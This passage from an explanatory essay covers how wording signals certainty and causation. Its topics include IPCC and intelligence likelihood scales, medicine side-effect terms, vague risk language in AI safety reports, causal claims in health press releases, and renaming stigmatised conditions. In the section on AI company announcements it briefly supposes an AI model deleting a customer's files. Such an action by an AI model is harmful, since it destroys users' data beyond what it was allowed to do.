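| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that opened when the reader pointed at the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. The other two formats failed mainly because people rarely used them. In the table group, 47% opened the table at least once, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. That works out to about 12% of sentences across the group, close to the one in eight that Budescu's team found. Readers used the pointing box more, but still for only about 26% of sentences, even though the instructions told them it was there.

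Readers who take a word as familiar as "likely" to mean 54% don't realize they have misunderstood it, so they have no reason to follow a link. A number in brackets reaches these readers too, and it spares everyone from having to remember a list of seven terms. Among people who opened the table or the box at least once, the overlap rose to 44% and 49% respectively. Both figures are still well below the 66% for brackets, probably because these people did not check every sentence.

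Participants could copy the numbers in brackets, so the experiment shows that they noticed the official meaning, but not whether they would remember it or believe the forecast. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside the range printed in the same sentence. The volunteers had also signed up to hear about a larger research project, so they may have been more interested in such questions than most readers. Participants who were better with numbers gave estimates closer to the official ranges.

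Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers interpreted "likely" more accurately when it was followed by "66–100%" than by "> 66%". Stating the upper limit shows that "likely" can include near-certainty.

Organisations could instead define the words to match how readers already interpret them. When asked about the words out of context, Wintle and colleagues' participants gave an average best estimate of 75% for "likely" and 22% for "unlikely", both within the ICD 203 ranges. This works less well at the ends of the scale, where people interpret even strong words as moderate probabilities, and it might leave an organisation with no word for a probability of 1 in 5,000.

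Many professionals resist printing numbers because a percentage looks like the result of a calculation. In a trial between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added figures such as "1/10" after its probability words. According to the trial's organiser, analysts objected at first but got used to the numbers, and the unit paid more attention to the judgements behind them. These studies measured understanding, and none shows that a government or agency made a better decision because its reports included numbers.

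### "Rare" and "common" side effects

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret probability words about health. In the seven studies it pooled, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average (95% interval 8–12%). Under the Commission's range for "rare" (0.01–0.1%), between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients would have the side effect, compared with 1,000 at a 10% risk.

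"Common" fares a little better. Readers put it at 59% on average, about six times the top of the official range of 1–10%.

The averages probably overstate how wrong a typical reader is. Individual answers for "rare" ranged from 0 to 80%, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot when the true figure is near zero. But in two of the studies, with 1,053 participants in total, an average of 70% of people gave a number outside the official range, and they did so more often for terms for lower frequencies.

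Readers of climate reports interpreted high-probability terms as less likely than defined, and patients interpreted low-probability terms as more likely, so both groups' estimates moved towards the middle. The side-effect scale also misleads because four of its five terms, including "common", cover risks of 10% or less, while in everyday speech something "common" happens to a lot of people. The scale suits regulators, who deal mostly with harms that few patients will suffer. But even when a leaflet follows the guideline, a patient who reads it without the numbers may be needlessly alarmed and refuse a useful medicine over a side effect that 1 user in 5,000 will get.

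Patients seem comfortable with numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. But doctors often avoid them. In one American survey, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests.

Printing the number does not entirely remove the word's effect, however. In one trial in the review, with 339 users of a cancer information website, people who read a word and a number together perceived a higher risk than people who read the number alone. If "common" misleads readers even with "up to 1 in 10" next to it, leaflets might do better to leave the word out. The case for using numbers alone is stronger for side effects than for climate findings, because side-effect frequencies often come from trials and the everyday meanings of the words are so far from the frequencies assigned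 to them.

### Severity and direction

People may also interpret a probability word differently depending on how bad the event is. Speakers often soften bad news. Teigen describes research on doctors who say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients who recognise this habit may assume a higher probability than the word suggests. But people may assume that serious harms are rarer than mild ones, and so interpret the same word as a lower probability.

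In the health studies, readers gave slightly lower estimates for severe events than for mild ones. They took "rare" to mean 10.1% for a severe event and 14.1% for a mild one, and "common" to mean 43.1% and 50.5%, respectively. Each figure comes from only three studies, and the intervals for "rare" overlap widely. Severity shifted the estimates by a few percentage points, while the official range for "rare" is a hundredfold lower than readers' estimates.

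Likelihood words also affect which outcome people think about. "Possible" makes people think about an event happening, while "doubtful" makes them think about it not happening, even when both words stand for the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned both phrases the same probability.

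A scale that fixes only a word's number therefore doesn't control which outcome the word makes readers focus on, and this matters most for unlikely disasters. A 5–10% chance that a dam will fail would justify evacuating the valley. "Very unlikely" is the correct IPCC term for that probability, but it makes people focus on the dam holding. A writer who gives only the word can follow the scale exactly and still fail to warn readers.

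### Governments and the wording of climate findings

Critics complain that governments bargain over the IPCC's terms. Scientists write the reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* describes one such approval session, held online in July and August 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement on human influence, and India argued that confidence in that influence differed between atmosphere, ocean and land. The scientists replied that the statement was factual. The delegates settled on wording that named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system".

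Saudi Arabia opposed "dominant" because it was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. Germany's delegate asked why the summary called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors explained that natural variation could temporarily mask the difference.

In these exchanges the delegates changed little of substance, and the scientists kept their main claims. The scale probably helps the scientists as well as their opponents. A delegate who wants "very likely" lowered to "likely" is asking for a different number, and the scientists can trace the original number to its source chapter. Without a scale, a delegate could propose softer wording and present the change as a matter of style.

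The more serious effect happens before the session starts. *Uncertainty* cites research in which IPCC authors considered leaving findings out of the summary because they expected a fight. Requiring defined terms can also exclude what scientists can't yet quantify. In the fourth assessment report, the authors left the rapid flow of polar ice out of their assessment, though they noted the omission. A city that plans for the middle of the range will build different sea defences from one that plans for the worst case. The guidance for the fifth report therefore urged authors to describe the full range of possible outcomes, including the improbable extremes.

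### Likelihood words in official AI reports

Two international bodies now publish assessments of AI that resemble the IPCC's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts. On 1 July, the United Nations (2026) released a preliminary report by its panel of 40 scientists and experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

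The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does not define its likelihood or confidence words. It uses "may", "could" and "likely" throughout without ranking them or giving them numbers. The closest it comes to a confidence scale is a list of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effects of AI on employment and the misuse of biology by private groups. The list helps readers see where the evidence is thin, but it doesn't grade individual claims.

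The International AI Safety Report does not define "likely" or "plausible" in its executive summary or introduction. Bengio and colleagues write there that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that safety measures will "likely" fail to prevent some incidents. Economists disagree about how far AI will affect jobs, whereas safety measures are almost certain to miss some incidents, so the same word describes very different levels of certainty. The report also calls it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically, which covers nearly everything that could happen.

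The UN's AI panel had only three months between its first meeting and its report, and it plans a full report for 2027. The IPCC had no common guidance until its third report, about a decade after its first. But readers of the AI reports have the same difficulty that readers of climate reports had before the likelihood scale existed, and the AI panels can draw on experiments that were not available to the IPCC's early authors.

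### Putting a number on a catastrophic risk

In its summary, the UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" sets no lower limit on the probability and almost no upper limit. It is close in meaning to "possible", the probability word on which people disagree most. In older studies, some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50%. If readers treat "may" the same way, the panel's sentence frightens some of them and hardly concerns others. Bengio's comment in the press release, that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, has the same weakness, because it would be true even if the risk were one in a million.

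"Catastrophic outcomes" covers several dangers with different evidence, so a version with numbers would need a sentence for each. The panel mentions, among others, novices who use AI to misuse biotechnology. A sentence on that danger might read:

> If safeguards stay as they were in mid-2026, there is a 0.1–8% chance that, by the end of 2035, an attacker with decisive help from AI will cause an outbreak that kills more than 100,000 people (low confidence).

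The figures are invented, but the form is realistic. The sentence includes a condition, a date, a threshold for the outcome and a range with lower and upper bounds, and it keeps the confidence level separate from the probability. It leaves out the matching IPCC term, "very unlikely", for the reason given in the dam example.

A range like this could come from multiplying three estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone makes a serious attempt with AI by 2035, a 20% chance that the AI then gives the attacker something they lacked, and a 10% chance that such an attack succeeds on that scale. The product is 1%. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product ranges from 0.125% to 8%, a 64-fold spread.

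Each of the three estimates needs its own evidence:

- For attempts, the panel would need records of past plots and of people caught seeking this kind of help from AI systems.
- For the help itself, it would need controlled trials that compare novices with and without AI on relevant laboratory tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A test that can't rule something out gives no probability, so the trials would have to measure how much the help improves results.
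- For success, it would need the history of similar attacks and models of how outbreaks spread.

Such evidence can't produce a frequency, because the event has never happened. The UN panel would have to rely partly on expert judgement, which the IPCC's guidance also allows through structured surveys. The panel already uses such a survey for the economy, citing economists' median forecast that AI will help US productivity grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030, and nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly. Bengio and colleagues include forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute. A survey on catastrophe would be harder to check, so the panel should publish the spread of answers along with the median. It could also score the same experts on questions whose answers will be known within a year or two.

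A 64-fold range is wide, but it is more informative than "may" because it rules out both a negligible risk and a 50% risk. It also gives next year's panel an estimate to revise. A serious objection is that numbers can look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Teigen describes a principle that partly answers this objection, which is that the precision of an estimate should match how much is known. A wide range labelled "low confidence" follows that principle, as long as journalists don't quote only the 8%.

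The ice-sheet case is the better argument against a strict rule. If an AI panel could publish only risks with numbers, its summaries would omit the least studied dangers, and governments that disliked a finding could demand a number to get it removed. Loss of control over an AI system would be an obvious candidate for omission, because there are no past cases to count. A panel that adopts a probability scale therefore also needs a way to include dangers it can't yet quantify, such as giving a confidence level and a plain account of what is missing.

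### How language models use these words

People now also get probability words from chatbots. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 language models assign a number to each of 11 expressions and compared the results with pooled data from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers for the rest, with the widest gap for "possible", at about 51% against 37% for people. When each model had to convert a number into a word and back again, the most capable models were consistent, while a few others did no better than chance. These tests measure how models interpret the words, but not whether they use them accurately. The paper cites earlier work in which models almost always stated near-maximum confidence,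 whether or not their answers were right. A chatbot can therefore use "almost certain" in its ordinary sense and still be wrong about how likely its answer is to be correct, and printing "95%" beside the words would not correct that.

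## Cause-and-effect wording in health press releases

The headline "Wine raises cancer risk" sounds more certain than a forecast that flooding is "likely". Readers can reasonably conclude that drinking less would protect them, yet the study behind it may have found only that people who drink more wine get more cancer. Wine could be the cause, but illness might also lead people to drink more, or wine drinkers might differ from others in other ways, such as how much they smoke. Researchers struggle to rule out these other explanations by only observing what people do, whereas a randomised experiment excludes most of them.

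Scientists and journalists often describe a correlation as cause and effect. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites a review of the 50 health studies people shared most online. In that review, 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles about them overstated the evidence for a cause.

### Where the exaggeration starts

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, examined whether newspapers deserve the blame they usually get for exaggerated health news. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities sent to journalists in 2011, and compared them with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated only if it went further than the paper.

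| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on scientists rather than press officers, because scientists normally approve the releases about their own work.

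The result for causal claims has held up. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. They found that 82% of news stories exaggerated causal claims when the press release did, compared with 16% when it did not. The link between exaggerated advice in releases and in news disappeared, perhaps because "exaggerated advice" is hard to define. For example, even a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate goes beyond the paper if a press officer added it.

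These figures are correlations, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge, and other explanations fit them. A press officer and a journalist might independently overstate the same paper in the same way. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from paper to news coverage and found that 17 of the papers' own summaries put a misleading slant on the results. In 16 of those cases, the press release and the news had the same slant. Sumner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only exaggeration that went beyond the paper. But a paper can hint at a cause without stating it, and a scientist who exaggerates a finding to the press office may also exaggerate it to a reporter.

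Press releases probably do influence the news, since journalists short of time take quotes and facts from them, but one experiment failed to show this. Bratton (2018), in *Examining exaggerated claims in science communication*, gave journalism students releases that differed only in certain details, and asked them to pick the newsworthy ones and write up one. The differences affected neither their choices nor their articles. Bratton suspected that the students had treated the task as coursework, which would make it a poor simulation of newsroom work.

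### What readers understand by "linked to" and "can cause"

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused the other. They sorted the phrases into three groups. They judged direct statements such as "makes" or "increases" the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase". The weakest group contained "might cause", "linked" and "associated with", which people did not consistently tell apart, even though "might cause" raises the possibility of a cause and "associated with" does not mention one.

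This research led to a wording rule, set out in the Science Media Centre's *AMS press release labelling system for new medical research* (2024). The centre, a British organisation that helps journalists cover science, developed the system for the Academy of Medical Sciences. Press officers label each release with the type of study and whether it has been peer reviewed. They use "reduces" and "can reduce" only for experiments, and "may reduce" or "is associated with" for observational studies. Readers already distinguish between these wordings, so they don't need to look them up in a table, as they do with the IPCC's likelihood scale.

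However, readers can rank cautious phrases such as "associated with" as weaker than "increases" and still infer a cause. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" took it to mean that X causes Y.

Writers can also get round a rule against causal language. The American medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine already keep such language out of reports of observational studies. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reviewed 66 medical articles, and 59 of them used the term "risk factor". Despite such rules, some used it to mean a known cause, or something doctors should try to change.

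A more serious problem is that the rule can weaken real warnings. Researchers can't ethically give people a suspected poison to test it, so evidence of harm comes largely from observation, while evidence that a medicine works usually comes from trials. A rule based only on study design will therefore soften warnings more often than claims of benefit. Most of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in humans is observational, and "smoking may cause lung cancer" would now be badly misleading. The research team allows strong wording for correlations when the weight of evidence is unusually large. The Science Media Centre's guide doesn't include that exception, but a press officer announcing one new study will seldom need it.

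### Rewording real press releases

The same Cardiff University team then tested the wording on real news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, persuaded nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders to send them health releases shortly before issuing them. They assigned 312 releases at random to four groups:

- For 64 releases, they suggested changes to the headline and main claims so that the wording matched the evidence. "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" if the study was observational.
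- For 79, they suggested a sentence explaining whether a study of that kind could show a cause.
- For 80, they suggested both.
- For the remaining 89, they suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers then found 2,257 news stories about the studies and coded their wording without knowing which group each release belonged to.

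The planned analysis compared the groups as randomly assigned, regardless of what the press offices did with the suggestions. A second analysis compared releases by the wording journalists received.

| Outcome | Planned: with the suggestion / without | As worded: with the careful wording / without |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim in the story matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
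| Story explained whether the study could show a cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

The only statistically significant difference in the planned analysis was in headlines, for the group that received both changes. News headlines matched the evidence 62% of the time in that group, 52% in the control group, and 49% in the group where the team had suggested only new claims. This suggests that rewording the claims was not enough on its own to improve headlines.

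The groups differed so little partly because their press releases were similar. Many drafts already used careful wording before the researchers saw them, and the press offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes and 60% of the suggested changes to main claims. In the final releases, about 76% of headlines matched the evidence in the groups with suggestions, compared with 70% in the others. For main claims, the figures were 91% and 82%.

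The differences are much larger when press releases are compared by their actual wording, but this comparison is no longer randomized. Press officers who write carefully may also work on different kinds of studies or deal with more careful journalists.

A rough calculation helps reconcile the two. The suggestions raised the share of carefully worded releases by 9 points. If the wording of the release caused the whole 28-point gap in main claims, they should have raised the share of careful stories by about 2.5 points (9% of 28). The planned analysis found 2. The sentence about study design appeared in 40% of releases in the groups with that suggestion and 17% in the others. The same calculation for that sentence predicts about 4.6 points, and the planned analysis found 5. The planned results are therefore about as large as expected if careful wording does pass from release to news. They are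 also small enough to be due to chance, and a trial in which the groups' releases differed substantially would settle the matter.

Press officers fear that cautious wording will reduce coverage. In the planned analysis, 55% of releases attracted news whether or not the team had suggested more careful claims. The uncertainty range, roughly 46% to 61%, is wide enough that a moderate loss or gain is possible. When releases were compared by their actual wording, those that explained the study's limits got more coverage (66% against 52%), though press officers may have included such explanations mainly in stories they expected to do well.

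The evidence is mixed on whether exaggerated press releases get more news coverage. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. But Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

### Slanted news and readers' beliefs

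Better wording in the news matters only if it changes what readers believe. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) rewrote 30 published news stories that overstated how well a drug worked, removing the slant from each. They randomly assigned 900 members of an American online community for patients and carers to read either an original or a rewritten story, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

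| What the drug study was | Slanted story | Rewritten story |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory research | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trial in patients, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 |

These are large differences for a single article, but the researchers changed more than verbs. They rewrote every headline, added cautions to every story, and changed or cut expert interviews in 18 of them. For animal and laboratory studies, their standard caution included the fact that under 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for patients. Adding that fact is closer to a content rule than a wording rule, so the trials can't show how much of the effect came from replacing words alone.

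Readers of the rewritten stories were also far too hopeful. A score of 5.8 for a drug tested only on animals or cells is hard to reconcile with a success rate below 1%, even if some readers used the scale loosely. The slanted stories made readers' expectations less accurate, and removing the slant only partly corrected this.

Boutron and colleagues had planned another trial, on news about observational studies of drugs, but could not find suitable stories. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence about "linked to" and "causes". Neither they nor Adams and colleagues measured what people did after reading. Adams and colleagues call the effect of better-aligned news on public health an open question.

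### After the 2014 study

The 2014 findings attracted wide attention among British press officers, so the researchers checked whether publicity alone had changed anything. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014, before the study came out, with releases from the first half of 2015. The share that presented a correlation as a cause fell from 28% to 13%.

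This evidence only compares before and after, and an earlier measurement weakens it further. The figure was 19% in 2011, under a similar definition. The original study reported 33% because it also counted differences between phrases that readers treat alike. If 2014 was an unusually bad year, some of the fall would have happened anyway. The 95% interval for the 2015 estimate is 6% to 25%, so it does not clearly show an improvement on 2011.

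Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the change was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that even if releases do shape the news, the drop in overstatement in releases would have lowered the news figure only to about 22%, because journalists add some exaggeration and remove some that was in the releases. The sample was too small to detect a change of that size reliably. The study also excluded papers that made a causal claim themselves, about 40% of those examined, and a rule for press officers would do little to correct those claims.

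The labelling scheme is voluntary, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Communicating medical science*. When Lethbridge, in *the labelling system for medical research press releases*, surveyed 29 press officers who used it, most reported little or no difference to their work, and 17% said it had, or might have, changed their language. One wrote that "we have always erred on the side of caution in our releases". Press offices that were already careful were probably the most likely to join, and they had the least to change.

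The problem persists elsewhere. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 university releases on chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head in sports such as American football. They scored the causal words in each release and in the paper's summary, and 39 releases scored higher than the summary. The method is crude because it counts words from a list, so a phrase like "does not cause" would get a high score. But most of the releases date from after 2014, so the earlier study's publicity evidently did not end the problem.

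### Company announcements about AI

Much AI news also begins with an announcement from an organisation that wants attention. In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives (Reuters Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities (Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*).

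The pattern seems to have continued. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism researcher Felix Simon describes a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says in the same article that reporters rarely return to check whether a product worked.

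*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news leans more towards cautionary stories about AI than news elsewhere does. But a cautionary story can still rest on a company's unchecked claim. For example, an AI executive's alarming prediction that the company's product will put most people out of work also advertises how capable the product is.

The cause-and-effect rule would apply to AI announcements with little change. Suppose a company reports that programmers who use its assistant finish 30% more work. If the programmers chose whether to use it, the most enthusiastic or productive may have adopted it first, and the headline should use "linked to". If the company assigned the assistant at random, "increases output" is fair. A press officer could apply this rule before the announcement went out, which matters because one release may lead to dozens of news stories.

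Cautious wording depends on press officers being willing to use it. The nine offices in the trial had volunteered, and many of their drafts were already careful, yet they still turned down most of the suggested headlines. Outsiders can check a university's press release against the published paper, whereas an AI company may publish only its own test results. Evidence that cautious wording loses little news coverage might persuade a university, but a company also writes for customers and investors, and none of these studies measured whether cautious wording puts them off.

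A company might welcome softer wording about its own failures. If its records show that its model deleted a customer's files, "may have deleted" understates what it knows, and journalists who copy the phrase will repeat the understatement, so their readers will miss the warning. The rule that Adams and colleagues tested guards against this in principle, because it requires direct verbs when the evidence is strong as well as cautious ones when it is weak. An AI company that adopted only the requirement for cautious verbs could use it to justify playing down its accidents.

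Journalists can correct a source that won't change its wording, but the health studies suggest they don't often do so. When a British university's press release exaggerated a causal claim, about four in five news stories repeated the exaggeration.

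## Replacing one word with another: schizophrenia, addiction and "climate crisis"

A press officer who changes "reduces" to "may reduce" tells readers that the evidence is less certain. Many replacement rules, such as the one against "committed suicide", are instead meant to change how people feel or act. Japan's psychiatrists adopted such a rule for schizophrenia in 2002, American news editors did so for addiction in 2017, and the Guardian, a British newspaper, did so for climate change in 2019.

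### Japan's new name for schizophrenia

In 1937 Japanese psychiatrists settled on a name for schizophrenia, a severe mental illness that often causes delusions, hallucinations and confused thinking. They chose *seishin-bunretsu-byo*, or "mind-splitting disease", a literal translation of the Greek roots. Japanese readers could see the split mind in the characters, though few English speakers notice it in "schizophrenia". *Renaming schizophrenia* (Maruta and Matsumoto, 2018) traces the later change of name to a 1993 letter in which a national federation of patients' families told the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology that the name was humiliating.

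The society formed a committee to find a name that was easy to understand and did not disadvantage patients. It narrowed the choice to three: the English word spelled out in Japanese script, "Bleuler's disease" after the Swiss psychiatrist who coined "schizophrenia", and *togo-shitcho-sho*, which means roughly "integration disorder". The society's members approved the last in 2002. The government endorsed it soon after but did not change the law until 2005, because officials first wanted evidence that people knew the new name.

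Newspapers adopted the new name quickly. In *Effect of name change of schizophrenia on mass media*, Koike, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2016) searched 23 million items from four national newspapers and a television news programme, dated 1985 to 2013. In 2002, 38.9% of the newspaper articles on the illness gave both names. After 2004, only three articles used the old name, according to a University of Tokyo summary (2015).

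South Korea's psychiatrists made a similar change in 2011, from "mind-split disorder" to "attunement disorder", but the old name stayed in use. *Data-mining analysis of media frame effects on social perception of schizophrenia renaming* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found 3,114 online news articles from 2012 to 2018 under the old name and 3,068 under the new one, so a professional body can evidently rename an illness without the press dropping the old name.

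#### What doctors told their patients

Before 2002, many Japanese psychiatrists did not tell patients with schizophrenia their diagnosis. The psychiatrist Mitsumoto Sato reported in 2006 that the share of patients who had been told rose from 36.7% to 69.7% within about three years of the illness being renamed. Surveys of patients show a smaller and later rise than these figures, which supporters of renaming often cite. *Survey about notification of the diagnosis in schizophrenic patients* (Kako, 2012) compares results from two earlier patient surveys with new ones from a university hospital in Hokkaido.

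| Year of survey | Doctors: share of patients told the diagnosis | Patients: share who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | | 56.1% |
| 2002 | 36.7% | |
| 2003–04 | 69.7% | 55.2% |
| 2009–10 | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Kako warns that the patient surveys used different methods and different kinds of patients, so the 11-point rise between 2000 and 2010 is only suggestive. Patients can also learn their diagnosis without a doctor telling them. In Hokkaido, 30.9% said they had found it in a document such as a medical certificate, and 13.1% had heard it from their family. That may be why more patients knew their diagnosis in 2000 than doctors reported telling in 2002. Doctors surveyed soon after their own society urged openness may also have overstated how open they were.

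Still, both kinds of survey eventually show more patients knowing their diagnosis, and the new name could plausibly have helped. A doctor who expects a word to devastate a patient has a reason not to say it, and a milder word weakens that reason. In Hokkaido, nearly all the patients whose doctors had told them their diagnosis had heard the new name.

But Japanese doctors were also coming to accept that patients should know enough to consent to treatment, and had begun routinely telling cancer patients their diagnosis. Maruta and Matsumoto point out that psychiatrists had redefined schizophrenia when they renamed it. The old concept was a progressive disease with a poor outlook. Under the new one, more than half of patients recover, and treatment combines medication with psychological and social support. So a doctor in 2004 had both a gentler name and a much better prognosis to offer, and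 these surveys can't show which of them made the diagnosis easier to discuss.

Openness may also carry a risk. The Hokkaido patients who knew their diagnosis and had been taught about it scored higher on a depression questionnaire than those who did not know (10.2 against 6.0 out of 27) and reported more suicidal thoughts. This does not show that the knowledge harmed them, because doctors had probably kept the diagnosis from the patients who were least ill. Those who did not know were more likely to have jobs (44.3% against 20.0%) and took lower doses of medication.

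#### What the public thought

The old name itself seems to have caused some harm. In a study from before the change, *Labeling effect of Seishin-bunretsu-byou, the Japanese translation for schizophrenia*, 189 Japanese students read descriptions of a person with schizophrenia and a person with depression. Some also saw the diagnosis. Adding the schizophrenia label made students rate the person more negatively on three of four items, while the depression label made no difference. However, the study compared a label with no label, so a different name for schizophrenia might have had the same effect.

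Twelve years after Japan renamed schizophrenia, Koike's team surveyed 259 university students about the old and new names. The students associated fewer negative stereotypes with the new name than with the old one, but more than with depression or diabetes. Only 41% recognized that the two names referred to the same illness, compared with 87% for dementia, which Japan also renamed.

The team then surveyed 143 pairs of parents and their student-age children (Koike, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2017, *Mental health-related stigma among Japanese children and their parents*). Of the parents, 64.7% matched the two names correctly. Those parents held more negative stereotypes about the new name than the parents who got it wrong (p = 0.049). The earlier survey of students had found the same pattern.

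Koike and colleagues take this as evidence that the renaming reduced stigma. But the benefit is largest among people who do not know that "integration disorder" refers to schizophrenia, which is partly why they think better of it. The p-value is also borderline, and people who know both names may differ in other ways, such as how much crime news they have read.

Gaebel and Kerst (2018), in *The debate about renaming schizophrenia*, argue against a new name in Western countries. They cite a systematic review that judged the effects on stigma inconclusive and found only one study of patients' relatives. In that study, relatives saw the symptoms as less severe under the new name, but their knowledge of the illness did not change. *The impact of renaming schizophrenia on destigmatization* (2024), a review of the name changes in Asia, is somewhat more favourable. It reports better public attitudes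 and more willingness to disclose the diagnosis, but no apparent effect on how the media portray the illness.

#### What newspapers wrote

Japanese newspapers adopted the new name but went on writing about the illness much as before. Koike's team sorted the individual words in headlines into categories and found the same proportions before and after 2002. Negative words made up 31.5% of the total for schizophrenia, 16.0% for depression and 8.2% for diabetes. After the change, 24.5% of the words in headlines on schizophrenia related to crime. *Overview of Stigma against Psychiatric Illnesses and Advancements of Anti-Stigma Activities* does report fewer stigmatising articles on schizophrenia since the renaming, but also more on bipolar disorder.

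The South Korean figures are worse. Kim, Choi and colleagues used software to sort articles by topic and estimated each topic's share of the coverage.

| Name in the article | Period | Crime | Symptoms, research and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2005–2010 | 11.5% | 62.3% |
| Old | 2012–2018 | 59.7% | 25.3% |
| New | 2012–2018 | 52.5% | 22.6% |

Coverage using the new name after 2011 was far more hostile than coverage using the old name before then. Renaming was not the cause, because articles that still used the old name changed just as much (middle row). The likelier cause is a run of violent crimes by people with the illness, including a killing near Gangnam station in Seoul in 2016. Crime reporters covered these cases whichever name they used.

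### "Addict" and "substance abuser"

In the United States, the Associated Press (AP) tried something similar in 2017, when it added an entry on addiction to its stylebook. Slate's *Journalists, Stop Using Words Like Addict and Drug Abuser* (2017) explains that writers were to avoid "addict", "alcoholic", "user" and "abuser" except in quotations and the names of organisations. They could write "he was addicted" or "people with heroin addiction" instead. Jeff McMillan, the entry's lead author, searched scientific journals before drafting it. The AP also discouraged "abuse" and "problem" in most uses, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2017).

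The AP could draw on some experimental evidence. In a 2010 study by John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff, 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences read a short description of a person with a drug or alcohol problem. The text was identical except that, by random assignment, it called the person either "a substance abuser" or someone "having a substance use disorder". The clinicians then rated how much they agreed with statements about the person. Those who had read "abuser" agreed more that the person was to blame and that punishment was appropriate. The two groups did not differ on whether the person was a threat to others or needed treatment.

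A change of two or three words shifted one of the judgements these trained professionals made, probably because "abuser" implies blame. The Recovery Research Institute's *The real stigma of substance use disorders* notes that people stigmatise a condition less when they think the person is not at fault and cannot control it. "Abuse" usually means deliberate mistreatment of someone or something, so the term hints that the person is both at fault and in control.

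But the clinicians were rating a paragraph. The experiment did not track their practice afterward, so it gives no evidence that their patients received different care or that anyone was more willing to ask for help.

Before the AP discouraged certain words about addiction in 2017, they were common in the news. In 2016, the share of articles mentioning opioids or addiction that used at least one of these words ranged from 56% to 94% across three major outlets. Raw counts like this exaggerate how often writers break the rule, because they include permitted uses. A story that quotes a police officer on "addicts", or that names the National Institute on Drug Abuse, follows the AP's advice but is still counted.

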